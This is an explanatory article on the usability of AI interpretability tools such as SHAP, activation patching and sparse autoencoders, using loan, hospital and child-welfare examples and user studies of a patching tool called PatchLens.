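# Usability of interpretability tools: from the user's question to a correct conclusion

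## Interpretability tools, their users, and where use breaks down

An interpretability tool is software that gives its user information about why an AI model produced its output. The result, usually called an explanation, may be a chart, a ranking of inputs or a list of words. These tools exist because a trained neural network is a very long list of numbers, which people can't understand just by reading it. A bank that has the whole list still can't tell an applicant why the model rejected her.

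Data scientists use interpretability tools to debug models they have built. Domain experts, such as loan officers and doctors, want to know whether to go along with a prediction, and lay people want to know why a decision went against them. Interpretability researchers study how models compute their outputs, and since 2025 AI agents that audit other models have used some of the same tools. Any of these users can fail to reach a correct conclusion, even when the mathematics behind the tool is sound.

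### What five common methods show

A generalized additive model (GAM) is simple enough to serve as its own explanation. Its prediction is a sum of one curve per input feature, roughly score = b + f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + f₃(age of oldest account), so a data scientist or domain expert can plot each curve and see, for example, how each level of income affects the score.

SHAP, the best-known feature attribution method, works on models that nobody can read directly. It scores how much each input feature contributed to one prediction, and the scores add up to the difference between that prediction and the average one. If a loan model's average prediction is 0.62 and its prediction for one applicant is 0.41, SHAP might assign −0.15 to her debt-to-income ratio, −0.04 to her income and −0.02 to her postcode, for a total of −0.21. Data scientists are the main users, but loan officers and customers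 often see their charts too.

The logit lens, activation patching and sparse autoencoders look inside neural networks, mostly language models, and their users are mostly interpretability researchers.

- The logit lens reads a language model's intermediate state as the words it would predict if it stopped at that layer. A researcher can see roughly where in the computation an answer first appears.
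- Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of a model into another. If a state from a run about the Eiffel Tower, copied into a run about the Colosseum, changes the answer from Rome to Paris, then that state carries information about which city to name.
- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that splits a model's internal state into many features, few of them active at once. People or other models then label the features, and the user sees which labels were active on a given text.

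With all of these displays, the user still has to draw a conclusion about the model from a curve, a score, a word or a label.

### Usable and true are different properties

The standard definition of usability comes from ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), part 11 of ISO 9241, which ISO confirmed in 2023. ISO defines usability as the extent to which specified users can reach specified goals with a product, in a specified context, with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. Effectiveness is the "accuracy and completeness with which users achieve specified goals". Efficiency is the "resources used in relation to the results achieved", where the resources include time, effort and money. Satisfaction is the extent to which users' physical, cognitive and emotional responses to using the product meet their needs and expectations.

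The word "specified" matters because ISO treats usability as an outcome of use and explicitly denies that it is an attribute of a product. So nobody can check the claim "SHAP is usable" until the users, goals and context are specified. A chart that a data scientist reads in a minute may not help a loan applicant at all.

Faithfulness is whether the explanation is true of the model. It comes apart from usability in both directions. A printout of every weight in a neural network is perfectly faithful, and no loan officer will learn anything from it. For the opposite case, consider the example that Hoque, Shin and Elmqvist (2024), in *Visualization for Human-Centered AI Tools*, give of what SHAP is good for: someone learns that a loan denial rested mainly on debt-to-income ratio rather than on demographic factors, and gains confidence and something to act on. She would gain the same confidence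 if the attribution were wrong. (Two of the seven experts whom Hoque and colleagues interviewed raised the converse worry, that providing an explanation may not be enough if people fail to comprehend it.)

In usability testing, effectiveness means how accurately users reach their goal. If the goal is a true belief about the model, a tool that gives a false explanation is ineffective by definition, however pleasant it is to use. It can pass a usability test only if the tester sets an easier goal, such as reading the chart correctly. The easier goal is tempting because testers need only the chart to check a user's reading of it, but they need independent knowledge of what the model does to check the user's belief about the model.

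Sovrano and Vitali (2021), in *From Philosophy to Interfaces*, applied ISO's three components of usability to a replica of an IBM credit approval system, in which a fictional customer wants to know why the bank refused his loan. Of the 97 participants they analysed, 48 got a static explanation and could search the web for the rest; the other 49 got the same explanation with clickable overviews of the concepts in it. Seven factual questions measured effectiveness, elapsed time measured efficiency, and a questionnaire measured satisfaction. The overviews raised effectiveness (p = 0.036, one-sided). Satisfaction looked lower and the median participant took about two minutes longer, though neither difference was statistically significant. So a tester can't use one component to measure the others. But the questions covered topics such as what a credit inquiry is and how an account becomes delinquent.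 None required participants to know whether the explanation accurately described the bank's neural network, so a tool with invented attributions might well have scored the same.

### The seven stages and the two gulfs

Identifying where use breaks down requires a description of use. The most common one in interface research comes from *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985). The paper attributes the difference between interfaces that feel direct and those that feel tedious to the distance between what the user has in mind and what the machine works with. It divides this distance into the gulf of execution, from the user's goals to the operations the system offers, and the gulf of evaluation, from what the system displays to the user's understanding of it.

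In *Cognitive Engineering*, Norman (1986) traced both gulfs to a mismatch between the variables a person cares about and the variables a system gives them. A person running a bath cares about temperature and total flow, but two separate taps control the rates of hot and cold water, so she has to work out the ratio and sum of those rates herself. Interpretability tools create much the same mismatch when a user wants to know whether a model is relying on the wrong thing and the tool offers column names, sample sizes and layer numbers.

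Hutchins and colleagues illustrated the gulf of evaluation with a water tank. An operator wants to control how fast the level rises, but the gauge shows only the current level, so she has to watch it over time and calculate the rate in her head. A second gauge that shows the rate removes this work. Suresh and colleagues have since designed an explanation interface around these two gulfs.

Norman later divided the cycle into seven stages. *The Design of Everyday Things* (2013) lists them as forming the goal; planning the action, specifying a sequence and performing it; and perceiving the new state of the world, interpreting it and comparing it with the goal. The middle three stages cross the gulf of execution, and the last three cross the gulf of evaluation. Norman presents the cycle as a simplification. People skip stages, and the cycle can start from an event. For example, someone may form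 a question only after seeing a strange-looking chart that a colleague forwarded.

Either the designer or the user can bridge the gap between the user's question and the tool's operations. The designer can offer an operation in the user's own terms, such as a button that tests a model's reliance on whichever input she names. Hutchins and colleagues point out that this makes the tool less general, because tasks the designer foresaw become easy but others may become impossible. By contrast, a programming library for activation patching allows nearly any experiment, but it comes close to what the computer scientist Alan Perlis called the Turing tar-pit, "in which everything is possible but nothing of interest is easy".

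Users can also learn to cross the gulf through practice, which makes it easy to misjudge one's own tool. Hutchins and colleagues quote an expert user of the text editor vi who thinks of deleting a word and finds that his fingers have typed "dw". The command feels direct to him because he has practiced it, though the gulf is as wide as before. A researcher who has run activation patching every day for a year is in a bad position to say how hard it is.

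### The gap before the first operation

Both gulfs apply to someone who already knows what she wants to find out. Norman includes a stage for forming the goal, but neither gulf covers it. In visualization, people often start with data but no definite question, so Lam proposed a third gulf, of goal formation, to account for the effort of deciding what to look for. *A Multiliteracy Model for Interactive Visualization Literacy* (Molina León, Valentim and colleagues, 2026) builds on Lam's proposal and notes that assessments of how well people read visualizations usually include a predefined task, so research on visualization literacy had not studied goal formation. Usability tests in which participants are given their question also leave it out.

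Tools also shape which goals people form. Learning to think in a tool's terms makes the tool easier to use, but Hutchins and colleagues warned that it may also prevent users from forming some intentions at all. Someone who has only worked with feature attributions will tend to ask which feature mattered most, and may not think to ask what the model would have output for an applicant who wasn't in its data.

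Subramonyam and colleagues coined the term "gulf of envisioning" for the gap between having a goal for a language model and being able to write a prompt that would achieve it. This overlaps with Lam's idea, but Lam's user hasn't settled on a question, while the user of a language model may have one and be unable to picture what to ask for. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, saw both problems when they watched eight people work with an AI agent that carried out a spreadsheet task one step at a time.

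They sorted the difficulties into gulfs of evaluation, execution and envisioning. For evaluation, four participants complained that computed values hid the logic behind them. For execution, five hesitated to correct the agent because they couldn't predict what a correction would change further down. For envisioning, three had trouble turning their goals into concrete instructions, and all eight wanted a "second pair of eyes" to suggest what to question. The study was small, and a spreadsheet agent isn't an interpretability tool. Still, the participants were checking an AI system's work, and they were often unsure what to scrutinize even though six of them used spreadsheets daily.

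### One question through seven stages

A hypothetical bank analyst has to find out whether a loan model relies on postcode, which matters because a postcode can stand in for ethnicity or wealth. She has a dashboard that computes SHAP scores. Each failure described below happens after the earlier stages have gone well.

1. Goal. "Does the model rely on postcode?" is really two questions. One is whether the postcode input moves the model's scores. The other is whether applicants with the same finances get different scores in different neighbourhoods, which can happen even without a postcode input if, for example, distance to the nearest branch gives the neighbourhood away. She doesn't notice the difference and never chooses.
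2. Plan. She has chosen the first question and wants an answer for the whole loan book. The dashboard opens on single applications, so she plans to inspect one refused applicant, whose scores reveal little about the other 200,000.
3. Specify. The model stores postcode as 300 yes/no columns, one per district, and the dashboard lists columns. She selects one of them and gets the share of one district.
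4. Perform. From a menu of nearly identical names she picks last year's model and presses run.
5. Perceive. The chart has room for ten bars. Postcode is the eleventh, below the edge of the window, and she doesn't scroll.
6. Interpret. She finds the bar, which shows an average share of 0.02, and concludes that an applicant who moved house would gain or lose about 0.02. SHAP doesn't measure that. It divides up the gap between a prediction and the average prediction, and the effect of actually changing the postcode could be larger or smaller.
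7. Compare. She understands the 0.02 correctly and holds it against her question. Nobody has settled how much influence counts as reliance, so the figure will reassure an analyst who hopes to release the model and worry one who doesn't.

None of these failures produces an error message. ISO uses the term "use error" for an action that leads to a different result from the one the user expected or the manufacturer intended, and notes that the user may be unaware of it. ISO prefers this term to "user error" because it doesn't assign blame in advance. In *The Design of Everyday Things*, Norman describes a landlady who couldn't open a jammed filing cabinet and apologised for being bad at mechanical things. She was wrong to blame herself, but she knew the drawer was shut. The analyst gets an answer, sees no such sign of failure, and reports the answer in good faith.

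The failures also need very different repairs. A taller window fixes the fifth. A better chart would not fix the first or the last, because the bank has not decided what it wants to know.

### Where response time and relevance enter

Response time is the time from the user's request to the tool's output, so it falls between performing and perceiving. The time the user then takes to draw an answer from the output is reading time, which belongs to the gulf of evaluation. Norman had a refrigerator whose two controls interacted and whose temperature took 24 hours to settle after each adjustment. By then he had forgotten what adjustment he had made, so he couldn't correct it.

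Even short waits in an interpretability tool add up, because one request rarely settles anything. Meng, Namazov and colleagues (2026), in *Making Software Meaningful*, note that the gulf metaphor assumes a task that the user completes in a single step. The analyst's task takes many steps. She looks at the whole loan book, then at one district that stands out, then at applicants of similar income within that district. Twelve requests at two seconds each mean 24 seconds of waiting. At ten minutes each they take two hours, and she will be strongly tempted to stop at the first plausible answer. Molina León and colleagues cite earlier work on visualization in which high latency lowered the rate at which people made observations and generated hypotheses. A slow tool therefore also hinders goal formation, since the next question usually comes from the last answer.

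Relevance is the degree to which an output bears on the question, so that a different output would have led to a different answer. Suppose the bank removed postcode from the inputs before training, and the analyst wants to know whether the model still treats neighbourhoods differently. The dashboard responds at once, the chart is clear and she reads every bar correctly. But the chart has no bar for postcode, because postcode isn't an input. The bar would be missing even if the model reconstructed the neighbourhood perfectly from other inputs, so its absence is no evidence that the model treats neighbourhoods alike.

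Better labels, colours or training can't close a gulf of evaluation like that one. Meng and colleagues argue, about software in general, that the gulf may be unbridgeable where user and software share no common meaning, and that adjusting the interface won't help. Sovrano and Vitali start from the philosopher Peter Achinstein's stricter view that explaining something means answering a question in a way that produces understanding in the person asking. On their reading, filling in the blanks of a template doesn't count as explaining. Even on a looser definition, the analyst's dashboard doesn't answer her question. She needs a different operation, such as comparing the model's scores for applicants with matching finances in different districts, and the dashboard offers only SHAP scores.

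## Finding out what users want to know

Before building the dashboard, the bank could have asked its analyst what she needed to find out and learned that SHAP scores wouldn't answer her question. Tool builders often start with the method instead. For *Position*, a paper about what is wrong with explainability research, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Eighteen had chosen a method for its ease of implementation or its documentation, 16 for its popularity, and only 10 because rigorous research backed it.

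### Interviewing users about a recent decision

*Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić et al., 2021) describes a procedure that starts from users' questions. Designers collect the questions in interviews, group and rank them, work out with engineers which methods could answer the top groups, and check the resulting design against the users' reasons for asking. The procedure is a good basis, but the interviews should begin with a real decision, and the ranking should depend on what users would do with the answers.

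A good starting point is a decision the user made recently, preferably one where the model's output surprised her. Liao and colleagues asked clinicians how they usually assess risk and then had them imagine an AI system that could help. This suits a system that hasn't been built yet, but what people can imagine depends on what they have seen. The nine clinicians came up with between 3 and 12 questions each, and the one who produced 12 had worked with AI systems extensively. A loan officer who overruled the model yesterday can instead recount what she looked at and where she got stuck. Surprises are worth asking about because they make people want explanations. For *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 design practitioners at IBM, who said that users' questions about single predictions naturally arose when a prediction was unexpected.

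Users' questions are most useful to a designer when recorded in the users' own words. One clinician wanted to know whether a patient was at risk because of not taking a drug as prescribed. A designer who records this as "why did the model give this output?" leaves out the cause she suspected, which is the one thing the display has to cover.

The next step is to ask why the user wants to know and what a good answer would look like. Both questions come from the 2021 procedure. The bank's analyst might have replied that a good answer would tell her whether two applicants with the same finances get the same score regardless of district. This would have clarified which of two possible questions she meant by "does the model rely on postcode?" and ruled out the dashboard. She might also have said how large a gap would make her hold the model back, which would have given the bank a threshold before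 anyone saw the results.

Next, sort the questions by type, since the type narrows down the methods that could answer them.

The last step is to drop the questions whose answers wouldn't change what the user does. One way to check is to write down two opposite answers and ask the user what she would do after each. The question of why a delivery will be late passes this test, judging by an example that a designer of a supply-chain tool gave Liao and colleagues. If the cause is the weather, the manager can do nothing about it, but if it is something small, a phone call may fix it. Another designer's example suggests that users don't need to know a model's exact accuracy, because they would have to check its output themselves whether the accuracy was slightly higher or slightly lower.

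The 2021 procedure ranks question types by how many questions fall under each, or by team vote. Counting favours questions people already know to ask, and it would discard a question that only one person asked, even if the answer would have kept her from a serious mistake. The action test relies on what people say they would do, which isn't always what they do. It can weed out bad questions with little effort, but it can't prove that answering the rest will improve anyone's decisions.

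### Question types and the methods that answer them

The types come from the question bank that Liao and colleagues published in 2020. They surveyed existing explanation methods, wrote down the questions each could answer, and added questions about the model's training data, output and performance, which made nine types in all. The table lists the five that a tool builder will need most often, all of which concern the model's reasoning. It leaves out a sixth type about reasoning, which asks how far a case could change and still get the same result. The last column is based on complaints from practitioners and, for the question about changing the result, on a hospital project described below.

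| Question type | In the loan case | Methods that can answer it | What tools often supply instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why? | Why did the model refuse her? | Feature attribution for that prediction; similar applicants with the same outcome | A long ranking in which few features matter to the user |
| Why not? | Why didn't it approve her, as I expected? | The features that separate her from approval; typical approved applicants | Feature attribution for the refusal alone |
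| What if? | What would it predict if she owed 5,000 less? | Running the model on the edited application; a plot of the prediction as one feature varies | A fixed chart of the current prediction |
| How to change the result? | What could she do to get approved? | A search for small changes that reverse the result, limited to changes she can make | The same search without that limit |
| How does the model work overall? | What does it rely on across the loan book? | The curves of a GAM; feature importance over many applications; a small decision tree that imitates the model | An account of the whole logic, when the user only asked about the top features |

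Users often ask "why" when they mean "why not". Someone who asks why the model refused an applicant usually expected an approval and wants to know what made the difference. A designer of a sales-inventory tool complained that LIME, another feature attribution method, would show that an item wouldn't sell because it was boot cut, but not whether a skinny cut would have done better. The interface needs a place for users to enter the outcome they had in mind, because the tool can't infer it.

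Liao and colleagues tested the bank against 170 questions that came up in the interviews. Of these, 124 fell under one of the nine types. They set aside another 22 as too specific to one product, and the remaining 24 covered matters such as how the system changes over time and what a term means. The 124 questions belong to types for which some method or document exists, but it may not have answered the particular question.

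The question types also assume that someone uses the model's predictions to make a decision. In a crime-analytics project where users configured their own models, Liao's team found new types of question about the configuration and the data it required. Interpretability researchers are even further from the assumed setting. They can use activation patching to answer a "what if" question about an internal state rather than an input, though choosing the right experiment is a separate difficulty. An SAE's list of labels doesn't by itself answer any of the five questions.

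### From 54 questions to a design

Liao and colleagues tried their procedure in 2020 with a team building a model for a large hospital. The model predicted patients' risk of events such as unplanned hospitalization. Nine doctors and research nurses, four of them from the technology company's pool of users, asked 54 questions. All nine asked why a patient was at risk, six asked how to lower the risk, five asked about the training data, and four asked about the model's performance.

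The designers in the 2020 interviews had repeatedly ranked performance last and recalled only three questions about "what if" or changing the result. The two studies covered different products, so they don't contradict each other, but they suggest that a builder shouldn't let designers answer for users. The clinicians' questions about performance also had little to do with standard metrics. For example, they wanted to know for which patients the model might work worse, and the answer could change how much a doctor relies on it.

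To show users how to lower the risk, the team chose an algorithm that finds the features whose change would most reduce the model's prediction. This was a correct choice according to the mapping from question types to methods, but the first design listed past emergency visits and mood disorders among the risk factors to eliminate. One clinician had already warned in an interview that suggestions had to be plausible and affordable, and that he or she couldn't be "calling everyone born in July".

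The engineers then stopped the algorithm from suggesting features that nobody can change, and the team linked many of the remaining features to actions a clinician could take, such as ordering a pneumonia vaccine or referring a smoker to a support program. The team caught the fault because it had recorded the clinicians' reasons as well as their questions. One reason was to find the most actionable next step, which the first design didn't help them do.

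The clinicians wanted to lower a patient's risk, but the algorithm finds changes that would lower the model's prediction of that risk. Such changes help the patient only where the model has learned what causes the risk. Suppose missed appointments predict hospitalization because both are common among patients who live in poverty. Reminder calls would then lower the predicted risk but leave the patient about as ill as before. Similarly, one clinician asked what had worked for earlier patients with the same risk profile. She needed a comparison of treatments and their outcomes, which an explanation of a risk model can't provide. Good interviews will turn up questions like hers that an interpretability tool shouldn't try to answer.

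For proprietary reasons, Liao and colleagues left out the final system and the last round of user research. Their only other trial, the crime-analytics project, was half finished. So there is decent evidence that the procedure can catch a bad design early, but these projects provide no evidence that clinicians went on to make better decisions.

### What practitioners say they need

Builders who can't interview many users can compare their notes with published studies. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners, mostly data scientists, from 20 companies. They distinguished the people who build a model, those who look for its faults (domain experts, product managers and auditors) and those who use its output. The goals interviewees described were to check and improve the model, to make decisions and discover things about the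 world, and to gain confidence in the model or win other people's trust in it.

Practitioners often wanted explanations primarily to win other people's trust. This complicates interviewing them about what they want to know, because a data scientist who asks for an explanation may want it for an auditor or a client, who would ask something else. Even a single output can raise different questions for different people. Practitioners at banks told Hong and colleagues that a customer who is refused a loan is owed a justification, while the sales representative wants to know how to turn the refusal into an approval. A data scientist in healthcare had to talk with doctors several times before choosing which features to display. The doctors always looked at the same five things, so a ranking of 200 features was no use to them.

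Hong and colleagues recruited through acquaintances and referrals, and looked for people who had already dealt with interpretability or had to explain models to others. So we can't estimate from their sample how many data scientists never look at an explanation.

*From Discovery to Adoption* (2023) covers a narrower group, 18 practitioners who worked with text data at one large technology company. Their tasks varied, but they had nearly identical difficulties with interpretability methods, some of which came from formulating the problem. A follow-up with seven practitioners found that self-described experts were "perpetual intermediates" who could benefit from regular teaching within their work, whatever their previous experience. This fits the gulf of goal formation, since familiarity with the methods doesn't guarantee a well-posed question. It also suggests that one interview at the start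 of a project won't be enough, even with experts.

The survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, six years after Hong's interviews, found broadly the same goals. Twenty of the 34 respondents wanted to understand patterns in data, 20 to increase trust and 18 to debug models. But only three mentioned compliance with regulations, which a very large share of Hong's interviewees had given as a main reason for needing interpretability. The difference may be due to the samples, since eight of Hong's 22 interviewees worked in banking, finance or healthcare. Neither figure can replace asking a tool's own users what they need.

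Fifteen respondents had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to end users, and 13 had trouble fitting explanations into existing work. Yet 26 said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that satisfied people may have been more likely to respond. They also note that Kaur and colleagues had earlier found practitioners who were enthusiastic about their tools but misunderstood them.

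### Two goals for one risk score

Sorting users by expertise and giving each group its own display may not be enough. *Systems for Usable Machine Learning* (Zytek, 2025), an MIT doctoral thesis, gives good evidence of this in its study of child-welfare staff. Zytek worked with a Colorado county where screeners decide which reports of possible child abuse the agency should investigate. A model scores each case from 1 to 20 to represent the probability that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years if they investigate.

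The screeners had to review a lot of data quickly, and mainly wanted the model to check that they hadn't missed or misread something. A caller's account may not sound alarming until the screener notices that many different people have reported the same child before. When she asks "why?" about a single case, the most useful answer is a fact she overlooked.

Supervisors take part in screening sessions, but they also have to make sure that the team's decisions are correct and ethical. They wanted to know how the model works overall and what it had predicted for past cases. A ranking of features over thousands of cases gives a screener little help with the report she is screening, but a supervisor who learned from it that the model relies heavily on one kind of record could change how her team uses the score.

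Both groups know child welfare thoroughly, and Zytek expected neither to have a background in machine learning. A designer who considered only their expertise would therefore have given both groups the same screen.

The interviewer should also check what users believe the model predicts. A screener wants to know whether a child is in danger, but the score predicts whether the child will be removed from home, which depends partly on what the agency decides later. Even a perfect explanation of the score would therefore answer a somewhat different question from the screener's.

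Sometimes the person who makes the decision never opens the tool. In Zytek's project on wind turbines, engineers decided when to send contractors up a turbine, but analysts first selected and summarized the model's outputs for them. A tool builder who interviewed only the analysts would learn what they pass on but could easily miss what the engineers needed.

### Does every explanation need an action?

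Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explainability research should have settled what its methods are for before developing them. To support this, they had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It classed 77% as proposing a new method, 11% as formally defining a goal for explanations, and 11% as including a user study. When the researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand, they agreed with 88%. With an error rate of about one in eight, either 11% figure could be quite inaccurate, but it would take much larger errors to change the overall finding that far more papers propose methods than define goals or include user studies.

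Part of their complaint is that papers leave their goals undefined. A paper should state what it explains and to whom, precisely enough that an experiment could prove its claims wrong. Counterfactual explanations meet this standard fairly well because their goal is to find the smallest change to an input that would alter the prediction. Methods that extract "human-understandable concepts" do badly because nobody has agreed on what counts as a concept. Their criticism of these methods includes SAEs.

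An explanation can meet that standard and still give the user nothing to act on. A counterfactual may truthfully imply that an applicant would get the loan if she were younger, and a heat map may correctly mark a lesion that the radiologist had already found. Moshkovitz and colleagues blame this on methods that never specify what the user can change, with whose permission and within what limits. A developer who spots a fault can alter the training data, but a doctor who spots the same fault may only be able to ask for a safety rule. This is a good reason to ask users in the interview what they are allowed to change.

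One objection is that useful methods often come before definitions, as they did in deep learning. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that rising predictive accuracy clearly showed progress in deep learning, and that explainability has no comparable sign. They seem right, but this is a better reason to measure users' performance than to seek formal definitions. If a tool reliably helped loan officers catch a model's mistakes, that would be progress even if nobody had defined "explanation".

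A more serious objection is that understanding can be the goal. The paper grants this and exempts research on model internals that aims at scientific understanding. Similarly, in industry, one data scientist told Hong and colleagues about a model whose main purpose was to find out what correlates with users returning to a social media service, so extra accuracy mattered little. Another practitioner found the top-ranked features banal and started learning something new around the fifth or sixth. Neither could have listed in advance the decisions that the answers would affect.

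Applied strictly, the action test, which asks what decision an answer would change, would rule out worthwhile questions from users who want to understand a model. A builder should instead ask these users what they expect to find and what they would look at next if they were wrong. For example, a researcher who uses activation patching to find where a language model retrieves a city's name may have no decision to make, but her next experiment depends on the result. This exemption doesn't extend to a tool that a vendor sells to loan officers as a decision aid. Claiming that such a tool helps them understand the model implies that it affects their decisions, so the vendor should be able to name a decision it would change.

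## Turning a question into an operation of the tool

A user with a well-posed question still has to turn it into something the tool can run. Suppose the bank's analyst wants to know whether an applicant's five years in her current job counted against her. Someone has to choose a method, the applicant or group to examine, what to compare her with, how to measure the effect, and how many runs to do. A different choice can produce a different answer. In some tools the user makes all five choices, while in others the builder has already made most of them.

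Several methods may suit the same type of question but compute different things. LIME, for example, fits a simple model around one prediction and reports that model's slopes, so its scores may not match SHAP's. A user can also overlook the right method, as AI agents do when they fail to call a tool that would have helped. The comparison is even easier to overlook, because a chart can look complete without it.

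### How the comparison group decides the sign

SHAP measures an applicant against a background group, whose average prediction is the starting point. For a linear model whose features are independent of one another, anyone can calculate a feature's SHAP value by hand:

SHAP value = weight × (applicant's value − background mean)

In general, SHAP replaces the background's features with the applicant's one at a time and averages each feature's effect over every possible order. In a linear model the order makes no difference, because changing a feature always moves the score by its weight times the size of the change. (If the features were correlated, some versions of SHAP would share the credit among them, and the formula would no longer hold.)

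Suppose the model adds 2 points for each year in the current job, and the applicant has been in hers for 5 years. All applicants average 4 years, so compared with them, her SHAP value for job tenure is 2 × (5 − 4) = +2. Approved applicants average 7 years, so compared with them, it is 2 × (5 − 7) = −4. The model, the applicant and her score are the same in both calculations.

Job tenure accounts for +2 of the difference between the refused applicant's score and the average applicant's, and −4 of the difference between her score and the average approved applicant's. Both values are correct, but an analyst who expected the model to approve her needs the −4. If the dashboard compares everyone with all applicants, it will show job tenure as a point in her favour, and the analyst will probably rule it out as a reason for the refusal. A builder can reduce this risk by naming the comparison group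 next to the chart and letting users choose a different one.

### Setting up one activation patch

Activation patching requires the same kinds of choices, but its users have to make more of them explicitly. Suppose a researcher wants to know where a language model holds the information that decides which city it names. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) works through this example with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and a second prompt that names the Colosseum instead. The experiment takes three forward passes (runs of the model from input to output).

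1. The researcher runs the Eiffel Tower prompt (the source), which the model completes with "Paris", and saves its internal states.
2. She runs the Colosseum prompt (the target) and checks that the model completes it with "Rome".
3. She runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces the state at one layer and one position in the text with the saved state from the source run.

Lincroft and colleagues tested this on Meta's openly available Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They copied the layer-20 state at "Tower" onto the last token of "Colosseum" at the same layer, and the answer changed from Rome to Paris. Copying that one state was therefore enough to produce "Paris" in this context.

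The source prompt determines what the patch can find, much as the background group does for SHAP. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives several variations on the Colosseum prompt. A source prompt about the Louvre changes only the landmark, so the patch locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark. An Italian version of the Colosseum prompt changes only the language, so the patch locates where the model stores the language. Patching between "city of" and "country of" locates the parts that determine which fact about the landmark the model recalls. None of these experiments will find a component that works identically on both prompts, such as one that only encodes that the answer must be a place.

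The two prompts should therefore differ as little as possible except in what the user is asking about. They also have to produce different answers, and each answer should be a single predictable token (a word or piece of a word, the unit a language model reads and writes). Lincroft and colleagues list several ways to get this wrong. If the prompt ends where a sentence could end, the model may predict a punctuation mark. If the answer takes several tokens, the user sees only a fragment of it. A stray space at the end of the prompt changes which token the model produces. Most naturally written text doesn't meet these requirements, so users have to keep revising their prompts.

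*reward-lens* (2026) describes a library for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers according to what people prefer. Preference data for these models already contain a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt, so the user needn't invent a comparison. But the two answers may differ in length, tone and accuracy at once, and then a patch between them won't show which difference mattered.

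Next, the researcher needs a measure of the patch's effect. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the logit difference, which here is the model's raw score for "Paris" minus its raw score for "Rome". Suppose this is +6 in the source run, −6 in the target run and −1 after the patch. The patch has closed 5/12 of the gap between the two runs, or about 42%, but the model still answers "Rome", so a user who looks only at the answer will conclude that the patch did nothing. The logit difference can also reveal components that push against the correct answer.

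She also has to decide where to patch and how many patches to run. Llama-3.1-405B has 126 layers, so a ten-token prompt gives 1,260 combinations of layer and position, and each layer contains smaller components. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with whole layers and moving to smaller components once the rough location is clear. A single successful patch is evidence about one location and one pair of prompts, but it doesn't show that the information is only there or that the same location matters for other landmarks. Researchers therefore test many locations and prompts, which multiplies the waiting time.

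The purpose of the experiment also affects the choice of prompts. For exploration, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching one component at a time, with prompts that differ narrowly. For confirming a hypothesis about which components produce a behaviour, they recommend using prompts that vary everything in the hypothesis and patching all the components outside it at once. The behaviour should persist if the hypothesis is right.

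### What a null result can mean

When patching a component doesn't change the model's answer, the relevant information may be elsewhere, which is how Lincroft and colleagues interpret this result. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two other possible explanations, which depend on the direction of the patch.

Researchers call the prompt that produces the behaviour of interest "clean" and the other "corrupted". In denoising, the researcher copies a clean state into the corrupted run to see whether this restores the behaviour. In noising, the researcher copies a corrupted state into the clean run to see whether this breaks it. The table shows the result when the behaviour depends on two components, A and B, and the researcher patches only A.

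| How the behaviour depends on A and B | Denoising A | Noising A |
|---|---|---|
| It needs both | No effect, because B is still corrupted | Breaks the behaviour |
| Either one is enough | Restores the behaviour | No effect, because B still works |

So denoising can give a null result for an essential component, and noising can give one for a component that is sufficient on its own. *reward-lens* makes the choice easier by pairing each direction with a question. Users run noising to find which components must be intact, and denoising to find which can reverse the model's preference on their own.

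Real models have redundancy like that in the bottom row. Some attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, take over when others fail. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. A fine-grained measure usually shows the remaining 30%, but a user who only checks whether the answer changed could easily miss it.

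A patch may also have no effect because the prompts don't differ in the way the user thinks, or because the software failed. Lincroft and colleagues point out that a researcher can use a null result to revise the experiment, but a learner can't distinguish it from a bad prompt or a broken tool. A tool could help by offering a patch that has to work, such as copying the source run's state at the final layer and final position. The model computes its next token from that state, so this patch should always produce the source's answer. If it has no effect, the user should suspect the software before drawing any conclusion about the model.

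### Three studies of non-experts

Lincroft and colleagues have tested whether people outside machine learning can run such experiments. They started with a workshop in which 13 philosophy graduate students worked through a programming notebook on the logit lens and then explored their own questions. Ten finished the exploration, and nine of them found signs of potentially interesting behaviour. One student, looking for gender stereotypes, entered "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and found "steward" ranked highly in several middle layers. The model's final prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student was still "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions" about the model's general behaviour.

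The students could pose a question and write one prompt for it fairly easily, but they struggled to design an experiment that would generalize. One student generated more variants than they could look through. The notebook also required students to read function signatures and chain Python commands even for simple questions. Several wanted to test whether the model used the information that the logit lens revealed, so Lincroft and colleagues included activation patching in the tool they later built.

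PatchLens runs in a web browser. It displays each prompt as a grid, with a row for every token, a column for every layer, and the logit lens's top-ranked token in each cell. To patch, the user drags a cell from the source grid onto the target grid at the same layer, and a third grid shows the result. Guided activities supply prompts that their authors have already checked. The user doesn't need to write code, but can only patch one layer and position at a time.

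In a pilot, ten philosophy graduate students from a later cohort used the first complete version of the tool for two hours with a worksheet. Nine filled in the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. The mean was 51.9, well below the usual benchmark of 68, and scores ranged from 32.5 to 75. Students found the interface manageable but couldn't navigate it without outside guidance, and several had forgotten the difference between the logit lens and activation patching. Two lost confidence in the tool after stray spaces at the end of their prompts produced misleading output. Lincroft and colleagues moved more guidance into the tool and made it correct stray spaces automatically. They kept the dense grid, which two students had found crowded, and turned down a request for patching several locations at once.

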